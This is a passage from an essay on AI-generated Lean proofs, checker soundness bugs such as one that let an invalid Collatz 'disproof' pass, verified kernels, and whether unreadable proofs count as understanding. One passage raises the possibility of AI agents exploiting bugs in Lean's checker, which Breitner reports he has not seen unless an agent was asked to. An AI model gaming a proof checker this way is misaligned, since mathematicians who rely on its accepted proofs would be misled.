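The Lean statement of the Riemann hypothesis was well formulated because people had written it before anyone had a proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that produced it. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. It excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but Lean requires a value for every input and assigns an arbitrary one.

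Other theorems are much harder to state. Axiom, a start-up, recently produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard has not met anyone who has checked the most intricate ones. He considers the proof itself the best evidence that the statement is right, presumably because a statement with a faulty list of groups would probably have been unprovable.

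Rubinstein (2026) describes the checks he ran at the University of Waterloo in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. All 175,187 files compiled, the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second kernel accepted the 1,484,729 definitions and lemmas behind them. A version of about 76,000 lines appeared on 25 November and also passed his checks. It is more than 200 times shorter than the original and much shorter than the 500,000 lines that Hales's team wrote to verify his sphere-packing theorem.

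### Checking the checker

Mathematicians had a good reason to use several checkers. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with the help of AI. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The disproof was invalid, but it passed both Lean's kernel and an independent checker called nanoda.

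De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the kernel failed to check one part of certain definitions. Anyone who put an expression of the wrong type there could derive a contradiction, and from that the negation of Collatz's conjecture. De Moura's team had a fix ready an hour after the bug was reported. Nanoda had a different bug, which its users had already reported and fixed, but Kumar's proof had passed a week-old version that still had the bug.

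Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, took this as evidence against storing whole proofs for other programs to check. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. De Moura partly answered him two days later, reporting that a specialised OpenAI model had since found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel and that nanoda had caught them all.

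A stronger remedy is a checker with a proof that it is reliable. Joachim Breitner supervised Claude as it wrote one, called con-leche. According to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), the proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche can never accept a contradiction. The proof assumes that this set theory is consistent. It needs some assumption of this kind because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if Lean could prove its own logic consistent without one, that logic would be inconsistent.

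Con-leche was one of the programs that accepted the Riemann proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has never seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to. Bugs in checkers are therefore a smaller worry in practice than errors in the statements being proved, which no checker can detect.

### Proofs that nobody understands

On the day Alpöge released his proof, Tao (2026) ranked three new results in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* by how well people had "digested" them. The result about frictionless fluids had a readable proof. The Navier–Stokes proof had a paper that experts could follow in outline but that needed rewriting. The Riemann proof came last because it existed only in Lean.

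In *After Math*, an essay that shares its title with Dick's earlier lecture, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede had already argued, after OpenAI's announcement in September, that an answer of this kind is not yet a solution. They distinguish two notions of proof. In the logical sense, a proof is something a mechanical procedure can check. In the intelligible sense, it gives people ideas they can grasp, explain and reuse. The two used to go together, because nobody could write a very complicated logical proof without first having the ideas. They think a real solution needs both, and that mathematics has aims besides solving problems, such as inventing concepts and asking better questions.

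They are right that mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true, but at least in this case, knowing only that it is true is more useful than they suggest. Mathematicians have proved many results that assume the generalized Riemann hypothesis, and all those that need only the version Alpöge proved are now theorems, whether or not anyone understands why that version is true. In 1976, for example, Gary Miller described a fast test for whether a number is prime, but he could guarantee its answers only by assuming the hypothesis. Alpöge's proof makes that guarantee unconditional.

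An unreadable proof can also become readable later. Tao expects digesting this one to take some time, but points out that mathematicians can at least talk to its human author. Within two days Rubinstein had posted a 265-page draft guide, written with the help of three AI systems. The guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims in the language of traditional number theory, but does not yet prove them. The 76,000-line version should also help, since a team could conceivably read it.

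The opposite problem, a proof written for people to understand that may be wrong, is older. On the same day as Alpöge's release, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, who had written it without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. Torres recounts that readers using AI models reported problems in it about eight hours after Vakil posted it. Masullo wrote the draft for people to understand, but in this field the ideas are worth much less if the proof fails.

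Some of the experts who built Mathlib worry about speed. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support putting mathematics into Lean but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. According to Hales, formalizing his sphere-packing proof took people about 20 years of combined work, whereas Anthropic's models produced 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. Buzzard had been leading a project to formalize that theorem by hand. In *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow observes that researchers have started to use Lean as a time stamp, to establish that they have a theorem before they can explain it.

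### The old forecast and the old picture

Simon predicted in November 1957 that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem within ten years. A result of this importance took 69 years, and it still does not exactly match his prediction, because Riemann stated the hypothesis and people chose to work on it. Wang's less famous forecast was more accurate. He expected machines to fill in the gaps in proofs that people had outlined and to check every step, which fairly describes what happened with Fermat's Last Theorem.

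The systems of 2026 start with a statement that somebody wants to prove, whereas the computer pictured in the 1950s starts with axioms and derives theorems from them. A neural network that often guesses wrong searches for the proof, and the axioms and rules are used only to check it. Turing said in 1947 that a machine cannot be both infallible and intelligent. These systems avoid the problem by letting the program that searches make mistakes and using a separate program to check its proofs.

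If we count only the proofs that the kernel accepts, the old picture is still true of such a system, because its output consists entirely of theorems of Lean's logic. Gödel's theorem therefore applies, and if Lean's logic is consistent, the system will never produce an accepted proof of that logic's Gödel sentence. This limit has not been an obstacle so far. The same network also writes English, failed proofs and plain mistakes, which do not have to be theorems of any sound system.

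Natarajan Shankar used a program to verify Gödel's first incompleteness theorem in 1986, and Paulson verified both incompleteness theorems in 2013 with the proof assistant Isabelle. Gödel's argument is ordinary mathematics that a formal system can express, so there is no paradox in a computer checking it. Paulson's version concerns a simple theory of finite sets that is about as strong as arithmetic. It shows that if this theory is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true but has no proof in the theory.

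Lucas claimed that a person, unlike a machine, can see that a Gödel sentence is true. Isabelle can prove that the Gödel sentence for the theory of finite sets is true because Isabelle's logic is stronger than that theory. To prove the Gödel sentence for its own logic, Isabelle would need a further assumption, such as that its logic is consistent, and so would a person.
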